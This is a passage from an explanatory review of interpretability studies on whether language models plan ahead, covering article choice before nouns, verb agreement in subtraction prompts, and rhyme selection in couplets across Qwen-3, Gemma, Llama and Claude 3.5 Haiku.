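Hanna and Ameisen used prompts that describe a noun without naming it. One ends "Someone who handles financial records is", and the expected continuation is "an accountant". The prompts begin with a complete example, such as a sentence about a biologist, because otherwise the models often continue with something other than an article.

Of the 458 nouns, 353 take "a" and 105 take "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the researchers measured recall separately for each article. Recall for "an" is the share of "an" prompts on which the model's top prediction is "an".

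All the Qwen-3 models tested had a recall above 0.8 for "a". For "an", the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, had a recall of zero because they always predicted "a". Recall for "an" rose with size in the 4-billion and 8-billion models but did not exceed 0.8 until the 14-billion model.

A model can look ahead and still choose the wrong article in this test. A person who handles financial records could be a bookkeeper, and a model that was going to write "bookkeeper" would be right to choose "a". Given the correct article, the larger models produced the expected noun more than 80% of the time. But "an" rules out "bookkeeper", so this result doesn't show which noun was most probable before the article was supplied.

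A second task avoids the problem by using arithmetic. The prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" has to continue with "is 1". The two smallest models failed on prompts that required "is", and the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance. Models with 8 billion or more parameters got the verb right every time.

The researchers then supplied the wrong verb and let the models continue. The small models still gave the right number almost every time, producing sentences such as "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but they hadn't used the result to choose the verb. Perhaps they did the subtraction only after the verb, when the number was the next word to predict.

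The 14-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models, by contrast, tended to write "1" after a wrong "is", regardless of how many animals were left. They used the preceding verb to choose the number, which is a use of memory, and this overrode the arithmetic.

These models had all received instruction tuning, which might have affected the results, so Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base versions. From 1.7 billion parameters up, the base models had a higher recall of "an" than the tuned ones, so the models didn't need instruction tuning to choose it. On the problems about dogs, the tuned models did much better than the base models. No base model reached a high recall of "is", although the base models could also subtract.

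### Tracing the article back to the noun

To see whether the 14-billion model used "accountant" to choose "an", the researchers traced the prediction back through the network:

1. They took a set of transcoders, separate networks that each imitate part of one layer. A transcoder breaks that part's work into 163,840 features, most of them inactive at any given moment.
2. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly and the words it makes more likely. A feature that responds to "accountant" and promotes that word gets the label "accountant".
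3. They ran the prompt with the transcoders in place of the original parts, adding back whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, so that the output stayed the same. They also held the model's attention fixed. This let them calculate exactly how much each feature raised or lowered each later one.
4. Starting from the model's prediction of "an", they followed the strongest effects backwards.

At the word "is", the trace contained features for "accountant". These activated features that promote articles, which raised the probability of "an". Even the models that did badly on the task had some noun features of this kind.

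For the larger experiments, a program selected noun features from those active at the last word of the prompt. A feature qualified if it promoted the expected noun, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most strongly. This rule could also admit a general accounting feature, which the words "financial records" might activate whether or not the model was about to name a profession. Finding a feature this way is therefore weaker evidence of looking ahead than changing the feature and observing the effect.

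### Turning the noun features off and up

The researchers set a model's noun features to zero when it had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five when it had chosen the wrong one.

Setting them to zero made "an" less likely on prompts that required it. Multiplying them made "an" much more likely, even in the 4-billion and 8-billion models. Neither change had much effect on prompts that required "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs information about the noun mainly to switch to "an".

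As a control, they changed the same number of randomly chosen features that were active at the same word. Setting these to zero occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them didn't help, so the improvement depended on which features they multiplied.

The mid-sized models seem to fail because they don't activate the noun features enough. When they wrongly chose "a", far fewer of these features were active than when they correctly chose "an". Strengthening the features often corrected the choice, so the connection from the noun to the article was already there.

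The noun features must influence the article mostly through other features, probably including those that promote articles. The researchers changed the noun features again while freezing all the others, so that the noun features could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker, and multiplying the noun features lowered the probability of the right article about as often as it raised it. This test was meant to rule out a simpler explanation, that the vector for "accountant" might happen to resemble the vector for "an", so that anything promoting the noun would also slightly promote its article. If another part of the network promoted both articles, that small increase could determine which was more probable. GPT-2's "an" neuron could be the last step in a similar chain from noun features to article.

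These interventions measured the effect on the article, but forward planning also requires the features to cause the models to produce the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening noun features while the models continued fragments of children's stories. The models often produced the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. Hanna and Ameisen take this as more evidence that the noun features don't promote articles directly.

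The result also shows how limited the mechanism is. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model only has to choose between "a" and "an". In the middle of a story, it would first have to write a context in which "an accountant" fits. Strengthening the noun features usually made the model write the noun without first writing such a context, which is forward planning without backward planning.

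### "An accountant" as a single unit

One might object that the model has stored "an accountant" as a single word that spans several tokens. Writing "an" would then be like writing the first syllable of "accountant", which we wouldn't call planning.

Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same mechanism appears when a model writes "there is 1 dog left", where it is much less plausible that the model stored the words as a unit. When the answer was 1, zeroing and multiplying the features for the number affected the verb as expected. The reply is good but not decisive, because "there is 1" is also a common sequence of words. Still, a model that had stored "is 1" as a unit would need the result of the subtraction to select that unit, so it would be using information about the number to choose the verb.

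The same is true of "an accountant". If a model writes "an" because it has selected a unit that contains "accountant", information about a later token has affected the current one, which is lookahead in the ordinary sense. The objection is stronger against the claim that the model fits the article to the noun, because a stored pair requires no fitting and would not help with a new noun.

Kim and Lee invented tokens to test new nouns in three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. These models represent each token as a vector. First, Kim and Lee found a direction that separates tokens starting with a vowel sound from those starting with a consonant sound. They trained a classifier on regular words, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on words whose first letter doesn't match their first sound, such as "hour" and "university". The classifier got 129 of 132 right across the three models,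 so the direction reflects sound and not just spelling.

They then made 500 random vectors that resembled those of real words and varied only how far each lay along this direction. They used each vector as an invented word in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", asked the models to translate the sentence into English, and started the translation with "I saw". The models almost always chose "a" when the vector was at the consonant end and mostly chose "an" when it was at the vowel end. They can't have memorized which article goes with an invented word, so they must have learned something more general. However, the invented word was in the prompt, so the models didn't have to predict which noun was coming.

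### Forecasting the next word

Kim and Lee also looked for signs in ordinary Wikipedia text that a model forecasts the noun before producing the article. They trained a linear map to estimate the hidden state at the article from the state one token earlier, then used the estimate to predict the word after the article. In the late layers, the actual word was among the top five predictions about 90% of the time, well above the rate at random positions. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 82% before articles and 45% at random positions.

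They then used the map in reverse to find the direction in the earlier state that corresponds to the sound of the next word. Moving the state along that direction switched the model's top choice of article in 84% to 90% of cases in the small models and 86% in the large one. Similar experiments switched the French choice between "l'" and "le" or "la" in 75% of cases, and the Italian choice between "un" and "uno" in 66%.

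These impressive numbers come only from passages where the model's top predictions for both the article and the word after it were correct. Such passages are easier than everyday text, where the coming word is often much less certain.

The switches may also have a simpler cause. By the late layers, the hidden state already contains a preference for "a" or "an", which is a good clue to the sound of the next word. The map may have learned to predict the sound from that preference. Moving the state along that direction would then change the article without involving any forecast of a noun. The switches happened only in the final layers, after the forecast had become readable, which would fit this explanation. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism through a separately trained map and didn't identify the exact computation.

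### Does planning begin at 14 billion parameters?

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found signs of lookahead for articles in all 23 models they tested, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, although the Qwen-3 results might suggest that it appears only in fairly large models. Their prompts asked questions with a one-noun answer, such as "elephant" or "whale". To steer a model from one noun to another, they took the average difference between its hidden states on questions about the two nouns and added 1.5 times this difference at a single position near the end of a new question.

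Steering made the other noun more common in the answers and shifted the articles to match. For example, steering from a noun such as "elephant" to one such as "whale" made "an" rarer. The steering changed the model's state before the model had written any of its answer, so that state must already have contained information from the question that later affected the article.

Several differences could explain why small models did better here. Maar and colleagues included two solved examples in the prompt, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", whereas Hanna and Ameisen gave one, usually with "a". They also kept only questions that at least two of three small models answered correctly. Finally, they measured a shift in how often each article appeared, which can happen even in a model that usually gets "an" wrong. So the size at which planning seems to start depends a good deal on the test.

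Steering the noun and the article together doesn't show that the model used the noun to choose the article, since the state might contain separate information for each. Maar and colleagues tested another possibility, which is that the model works out the right verb without representing the answer it is about to give. They call this improvisation. They gave a subtraction task to Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters. When the right answer was "are 3", steering towards 1 produced "is" 9.4% of the time and "1" 9.0% of the time. For one question about lost keys, the rates were 93% and 58%. Only ten test questions seem to have had this answer, so the question about lost keys may account for nearly all of the average effect on the verb.

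The researchers reason that if the model were improvising, steering should change the number only by changing the verb first. But when they added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1", so steering must have affected the number in some other way. They conclude that, at least in some cases, the model has a representation of the answer that it uses for both words. This is plausible, but the steering vector could have changed two separate pieces of information, one for the verb and one for the number.

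### Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

Spanish articles must match the gender of the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on 411 nouns. One prompt, for example, described a sea animal with eight tentacles and should continue with "el pulpo" (the octopus). The models usually got the masculine "el" right. Recall of the feminine "la" improved with model size but never exceeded 0.6.

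Zeroing or multiplying the noun features had little effect, mainly because there were few to change. Those the researchers found tended to represent the word in English. "Octopus" has no grammatical gender, so its feature would have to activate something about "pulpo" before it could help choose the article. The researchers suspect that Qwen-3 isn't very good at Spanish.

The results were better in Chinese, which Qwen models handle well. Chinese uses a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English does in "two loaves of bread", and the choice of measure word depends on the noun. The researchers wrote ten sentences with different measure words and replaced the noun features in one sentence with those from another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% of cases in the smallest model and in 52% in the most successful one. About half of this effect remained when they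 froze the other features. They suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the noun features can promote them directly. The sample of ten sentences is also very small.

### How much an article says about a long text

The experiments on "an" are good evidence that a language model can use a representation of a word it hasn't written yet to choose the word before it. They are weaker evidence about long texts, because the prompt nearly determines the noun and only one word has to fit it. A novelist who plants a clue in chapter 2, by contrast, has to choose among many possible endings and fit many sentences to the one she chooses.

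Articles are also unusually easy to learn from. In the 10 million tokens of the GPT-2 study, "an" appeared about once every 800 tokens. Wherever "an" appears in training text, a model that hasn't prepared for the noun has a higher loss on the next prediction. A clue that matters 5,000 words later is much rarer, takes a different form in every story, and may hardly affect the loss on any single token.

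Hanna and Ameisen think models learn planning piece by piece, starting with common tasks where it lowers the loss most. They found different mechanisms for different tasks, so a model that can prepare for "accountant" doesn't necessarily have a general planning ability that would also work for a plot. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, they rarely saw planning several tokens ahead.

Choosing articles better would also not prevent most of the contradictions in long stories. A model can use "a" and "an" correctly throughout a story and still change Dorian's eyes from blue to emerald.

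## Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

When a model writes "an accountant", only the article has to fit the noun. A rhyme can affect a whole line, because the earlier words have to make "rabbit" a natural ending. Couplets therefore test whether a model prepares several words ahead.

A model could write the second line of a couplet in two ways. It could choose the last word first and then write a line that leads to it. Or it could write one plausible word after another, favouring words that usually appear near a likely rhyme, and choose the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

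### How a line can drift towards its rhyme

In 2023, GPT-3 wrote a poem about an angry turtle. The poem ends by describing the turtle as "kind and true" and rhyming this with "he'll be friends with you". Most words that rhyme with "true", such as "stew" and "queue", could hardly follow "friends with", so GPT-3 seems to have already chosen "you" when it wrote "with".

But correlations in the training text could produce the same line. In rhymed poetry, a line that follows one ending in "true" often ends in "you", so it also contains more of the words that usually come before "you". A model can learn to write those words after a "true" line without representing "you". Each of them makes the next more likely, and after "he'll be friends with", "you" is the obvious choice. Even with the last word of every second line removed from the training poems, the model could still learn to write lines that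 lead up to "you".

The turtle poem also hints at how GPT-3 chose its rhymes, because the second word of a pair tends to fit worse than the first. The turtle sulks in his "shell", and then his mood is so sour that he "cannot tell". "Shell" belongs in a poem about a turtle, whereas "tell" changes the subject from his anger to his inability to explain it. A poet who had chosen both words in advance could have found a better pair. However, this is evidence only against planning before the first line, because once that line ends in "shell", even a model that picks its next rhyme before starting the second line has a limited choice.

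Researchers can test the two accounts by changing the model's features at the end of the first line. If the model has already chosen "rabbit", replacing that choice should change both the last word of the next line and the words that lead up to it. If the model is writing without a planned rhyme, there should be no active "rabbit" feature to replace at that point.

### The carrot and the rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

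The researchers traced the word "rabbit" back through Haiku's network using a transcoder with 30 million features. At the line break after the first line, which is a token in its own right, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". This happened before Haiku had written any of the second line, and those features later helped to produce "rabbit". The researchers had expected features for sound and for meaning to combine only at the last moment.

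Since such a trace comes from a simplified copy of the network, the researchers tested it by changing the features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku tended to end the line with "habit" instead. The rest of the line changed too. Maar and colleagues quote one result, "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer compares the hunger to anything. This fits a second trace, in which the "rabbit" features promoted the word "like" through features that are active before comparisons.

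Lindsey and colleagues also inserted features for words unrelated to the poem, such as "rabbit" or "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and without an insertion, Haiku ended the second line with "peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With "rabbit" inserted, it wrote that the moon lit "the path of a lone white rabbit". In a poem about boxes of books, it wrote that the stories made the pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit".

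Drift can't easily explain these lines, because poems about books don't usually end up mentioning rabbits. The inserted feature caused the last word and changed the earlier words to fit it, so these cases meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning. One published example ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal more than the word "rabbit".

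The inserted words don't rhyme with the first lines, so these experiments show only that Haiku can write towards a word once its feature is active. The evidence that it chooses rhymes this way comes from the carrot couplet, where the "rabbit" and "habit" features became active without interference.

### How far the Haiku result reaches

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They suggest that Haiku may not always plan, or that the transcoder may lack features for some of the planned words. They also say their tracing method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as successes, not as a fair sample. Maar and colleagues add that outside researchers can't reproduce the work because Haiku is a closed model.

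The position of the effect is also weaker evidence of planning than it first looks. In the carrot couplet, changing the features affected the final word only when the change was made at the line break, which seemed to identify where Haiku plans. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated this kind of test on small open models and found the effect concentrated at a single position in all 247 pairs where it could detect one. But any change of this kind had the most influence at that position, so a sharp peak there is little evidence of planning. This objection doesn't affect the finding that Haiku's lines changed to suit the inserted word.

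### Fetching the rhyme near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same mechanism in Qwen-3 models. Ameisen had also worked on the Haiku study. They had the 32-billion-parameter model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, so that no model could complete a couplet from memory. Each model then wrote a second line, and a program checked the rhyme against a pronouncing dictionary.

The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Its score rose to about 80% when the program also counted words that shared only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page". The smallest model often didn't rhyme at all. For example, after a line ending in "emerald trees", it wrote about moonlight on "the water's edge".

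The researchers then traced the rhyming word in up to 100 successful couplets for each model. In the larger models, the process usually went like this:

1. The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan for its ending.
2. As the line nears its end, features that typically come a few tokens before a line break become active.
3. These features make the model attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark the end of a line of poetry.
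4. Attention copies features for the rhyme sound from there into the second line.
5. The copied features raise the probability of words with that sound until the model writes one.

Given the first line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model completed the couplet with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid", where standard English would have "lay". A model that selects a rhyme only near the end of the line may well have to use nonstandard grammar to fit one in.

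To test this account, the researchers strengthened the near-the-end features just after a line began. In all but the smallest model, the rhyme then came more than two tokens early. Sometimes several rhymes came in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers reversed the features, these models rhymed less than 20% of the time, even on couplets they had rhymed before. Turning five attention heads away from the end of the first line also reduced rhyming, but by less.

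A model that works this way relies mostly on memory, so it can write rhyming couplets without choosing a line's last word before starting the line.

### Changing the rhyme without preparing for it

Hanna and Ameisen also tried to change the rhyme in advance. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for that line's rhyme sound and inserted strengthened rhyme features from another couplet. The 14-billion-parameter model then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The effect is substantial because the model normally rhymed only 60% of the time, and it counts as forward planning.

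Steering also changed the middle of the line. In the two largest models tested, the steered line departed from the original sooner than a randomly sampled line did. To test whether these changes made the line suit the new rhyme better, the researchers removed the last word from the original line and the steered line, then had the model finish each while they steered it towards the new rhyme.

If the steered line had set up the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it than after the other line, but the rates were about equal. When the researchers stopped steering and had the model finish the steered lines, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the wording of those lines evidently still allowed the original rhyme.

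This negative result about backward planning is not conclusive. The researchers' rule for finding rhyme features missed a fair number of them, so the steering may have changed only part of whatever plan the model had. The results for the larger models also leaned slightly towards backward planning.

### Preparing a short phrase

In a minority of couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models activated a feature for a particular word shortly before writing it. In one couplet, a "night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". This feature could explain why the model wrote "in the", since many other rhymes would have needed different words before them.

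Hanna and Ameisen tested whether these features shape the words before the rhyme by strengthening them while the models continued fragments of children's stories. In one story, a girl called Mia goes for a walk, sees a cat and starts to follow it. When they strengthened the "night" feature, the model wrote that she "saw a cat in the night". Strengthening a "dream" feature often led to "recurring dream" or "American dream".

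At other times the target word appeared where it made no sense. The researchers counted a success only if the text contained the word, stayed coherent up to that point and had changed to accommodate it. Even the 14-billion-parameter model met all three conditions in only about 10% of cases. These examples look like the choice of "an" before "accountant", but extended over two or three words.

### Evidence of preparation in 23 models

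Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from the 23 models they had also tested on articles, including several from the Qwen-3 family. They used ten groups of rhyming words, with 105 first lines for each. As before, they steered the models at one token near the end of the first line, but this time from one group of rhymes towards another.

Gemma 2 9B, for example, followed a first line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The steering changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

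To measure how much a line prepares for its rhyme, researchers removed the first line of a finished couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. For example, the model might see only "And stood for years, enduring every", from a couplet that rhymed "brick" with "trick". If it restores a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, the rest of the second line must contain clues to that rhyme.

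All 23 models did better than chance. Lines written under steering also pointed towards the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines did towards their own rhymes. Maar and colleagues therefore conclude that all these models plan backwards, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of backward planning in Qwen-3.

Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, so the model could produce the new rhyme even if the second line did little to prepare for it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, leaving the second as the only clue to the rhyme, so their test can detect much weaker preparation.

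This test is also easier to pass without planning the line. Almost any model would complete "he'll be friends with" with "you", even if it had reached those words without a rhyme in mind. A model that retrieves the rhyme sound only three words before the end can also pass, because those last words may already suit that sound. The steering could also have changed the line's subject as well as its sound. "Night", "light" and "bright" have related meanings, so steering towards that group may make a line more likely to mention the sky.

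Gemma 2 9B appears to do much of its preparation late. In four couplets, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect around the middle of the second line. These heads attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second, but they substantially affect the prediction at only a few positions, usually near the end. This is closer to the late fetching in Qwen-3 than to Haiku's early choice of "rabbit".

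Maar and colleagues also tried to steer two models towards a single word instead of a group of rhymes. After a first line ending in "tight", they tried to make the second line end in either "night" or "light". Steering changed the probability of the target word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 50% in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that models may begin to plan particular words as they grow larger. At the end of the first line, the smaller model seems to have settled on the sound more than on the word.

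### Whether models use the line break

In Haiku, the features for the planned words were active at the line break. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme by steering at the last word of the first line in every model they tested. But steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and not in others such as Llama 3.1 8B.

Individual features showed the same contrast. Gemma 2 9B has a feature that is active on words rhyming with "night". It was also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, where no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B wasn't noticeably active at the line break.

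Ma and Rui tested 14 models to find out whether the rhyme was merely readable at the line break or the models also used it from there. First they trained probes to predict the rhyming word and compared the probes' accuracy at the line break with their accuracy one token later. In Gemma 3, accuracy was higher at the line break, by 0.11 in the smallest model and 0.38 in the largest, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen-3 and Llama 3, only the larger models showed a clear gap in the line break's favor.

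For the causal test, they swapped hidden states within five pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". After a successful swap, "She felt a sudden sense of fright" could lead to "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the other first line in the pair when they swapped the state in every layer.

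| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
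| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B made much use of the line break. The rhyme was also readable there in the largest Qwen-3 and Llama 3 models, but changing it made almost no difference.

Ma and Rui also swapped states in Gemma 3 27B one layer at a time. In the early layers, changing the last word's state changed the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, that effect dropped sharply, and changing the line break's state changed the rhyme instead. Five attention heads, all in layers 28 and 30, did most of the copying of information from the last word to the line break. Changing only the information these heads carried produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole state at the best single layer.

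The line break isn't essential, however. Gemma 3 27B could still rhyme and prepare its lines well when Maar and colleagues prevented it from attending to either the line break or the last word of the first line. It did badly when they blocked both.

### A remembered sound or a planned word

The state at the line break may record only that the first line ended in "-ight", which doesn't mean the model has chosen "night". Swapping in a state from a "fear" line may simply replace that record with a false one. This objection is even stronger for steering at the last word, which worked in every model.

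Haiku's "rabbit" feature differs from a remembered sound because the word doesn't appear in the first line. The feature represents one of several possible endings, and it helped lead Haiku to write "like". A remembered sound could also count as lookahead if it led the model to write words that make a rhyme possible. Ma and Rui's test of the final rhyme can't show whether it did. They also supplied the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the model couldn't change them.

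### Size, training or method

Small models show the least sign of planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* tested Gemma 2 2B on the carrot line, and the model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Suppressing the "habit" feature didn't change the words before that word. "Habit" rhymes and "crunchy" suits the carrot, but "crunchy habit" is an odd phrase.

*Planning or Improvisation?* tested models of up to 2.6 billion parameters by changing their features at the line break as they composed 8,640 lines. These changes never shifted the rhyme. They almost completely determined the next token, but their influence faded within the line. Making the same changes just before the rhyming word did redirect the rhyme. So these models may choose the rhyme at that point, or they may have a plan that the available features don't capture. The paper also suggests that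 the models may be too small to plan, since it assumes Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger.

Size can't explain all the differences, though. Gemma 2 9B uses the line break, while Gemma 3 12B and the far larger Llama 3 70B don't. Maar and colleagues also found that, among instruction-tuned models, Gemma 3 1B rhymed slightly better than Qwen-3 8B.

Differences in how the models split text into tokens don't seem to explain this. The Gemma models have larger vocabularies and treat about 70% of the rhyming words as single tokens, compared with 51% for Llama 3 and Qwen-3. But the results hardly changed when Maar and colleagues used only first lines whose last word was a single token in every model. Llama 3 and Qwen-3 also merge a comma and a line break into one token, which might interfere with a test at the line break. But the lines Maar and colleagues print don't end in commas, and those models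 still made little use of the line break.

Training probably matters, since instruction-tuned models generally rhymed better than their base versions and scored higher on measures of planning. But even the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B used the line break. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own text, may encourage planning. That could help explain Haiku's behaviour, but none of these studies followed a model through such training.

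The experiments on Haiku and the open models differ too much to compare directly. Lindsey and colleagues looked for particular words in Haiku, while most of the experiments on open models changed a rhyme sound. Of the open models, Gemma 3 27B is the most likely to have a mechanism like Haiku's, because it uses the line break and responds most to steering towards a single word. For a closer comparison, researchers could insert an unrelated word such as "green" at Gemma's line break and check whether the rest of the line changes to fit it.
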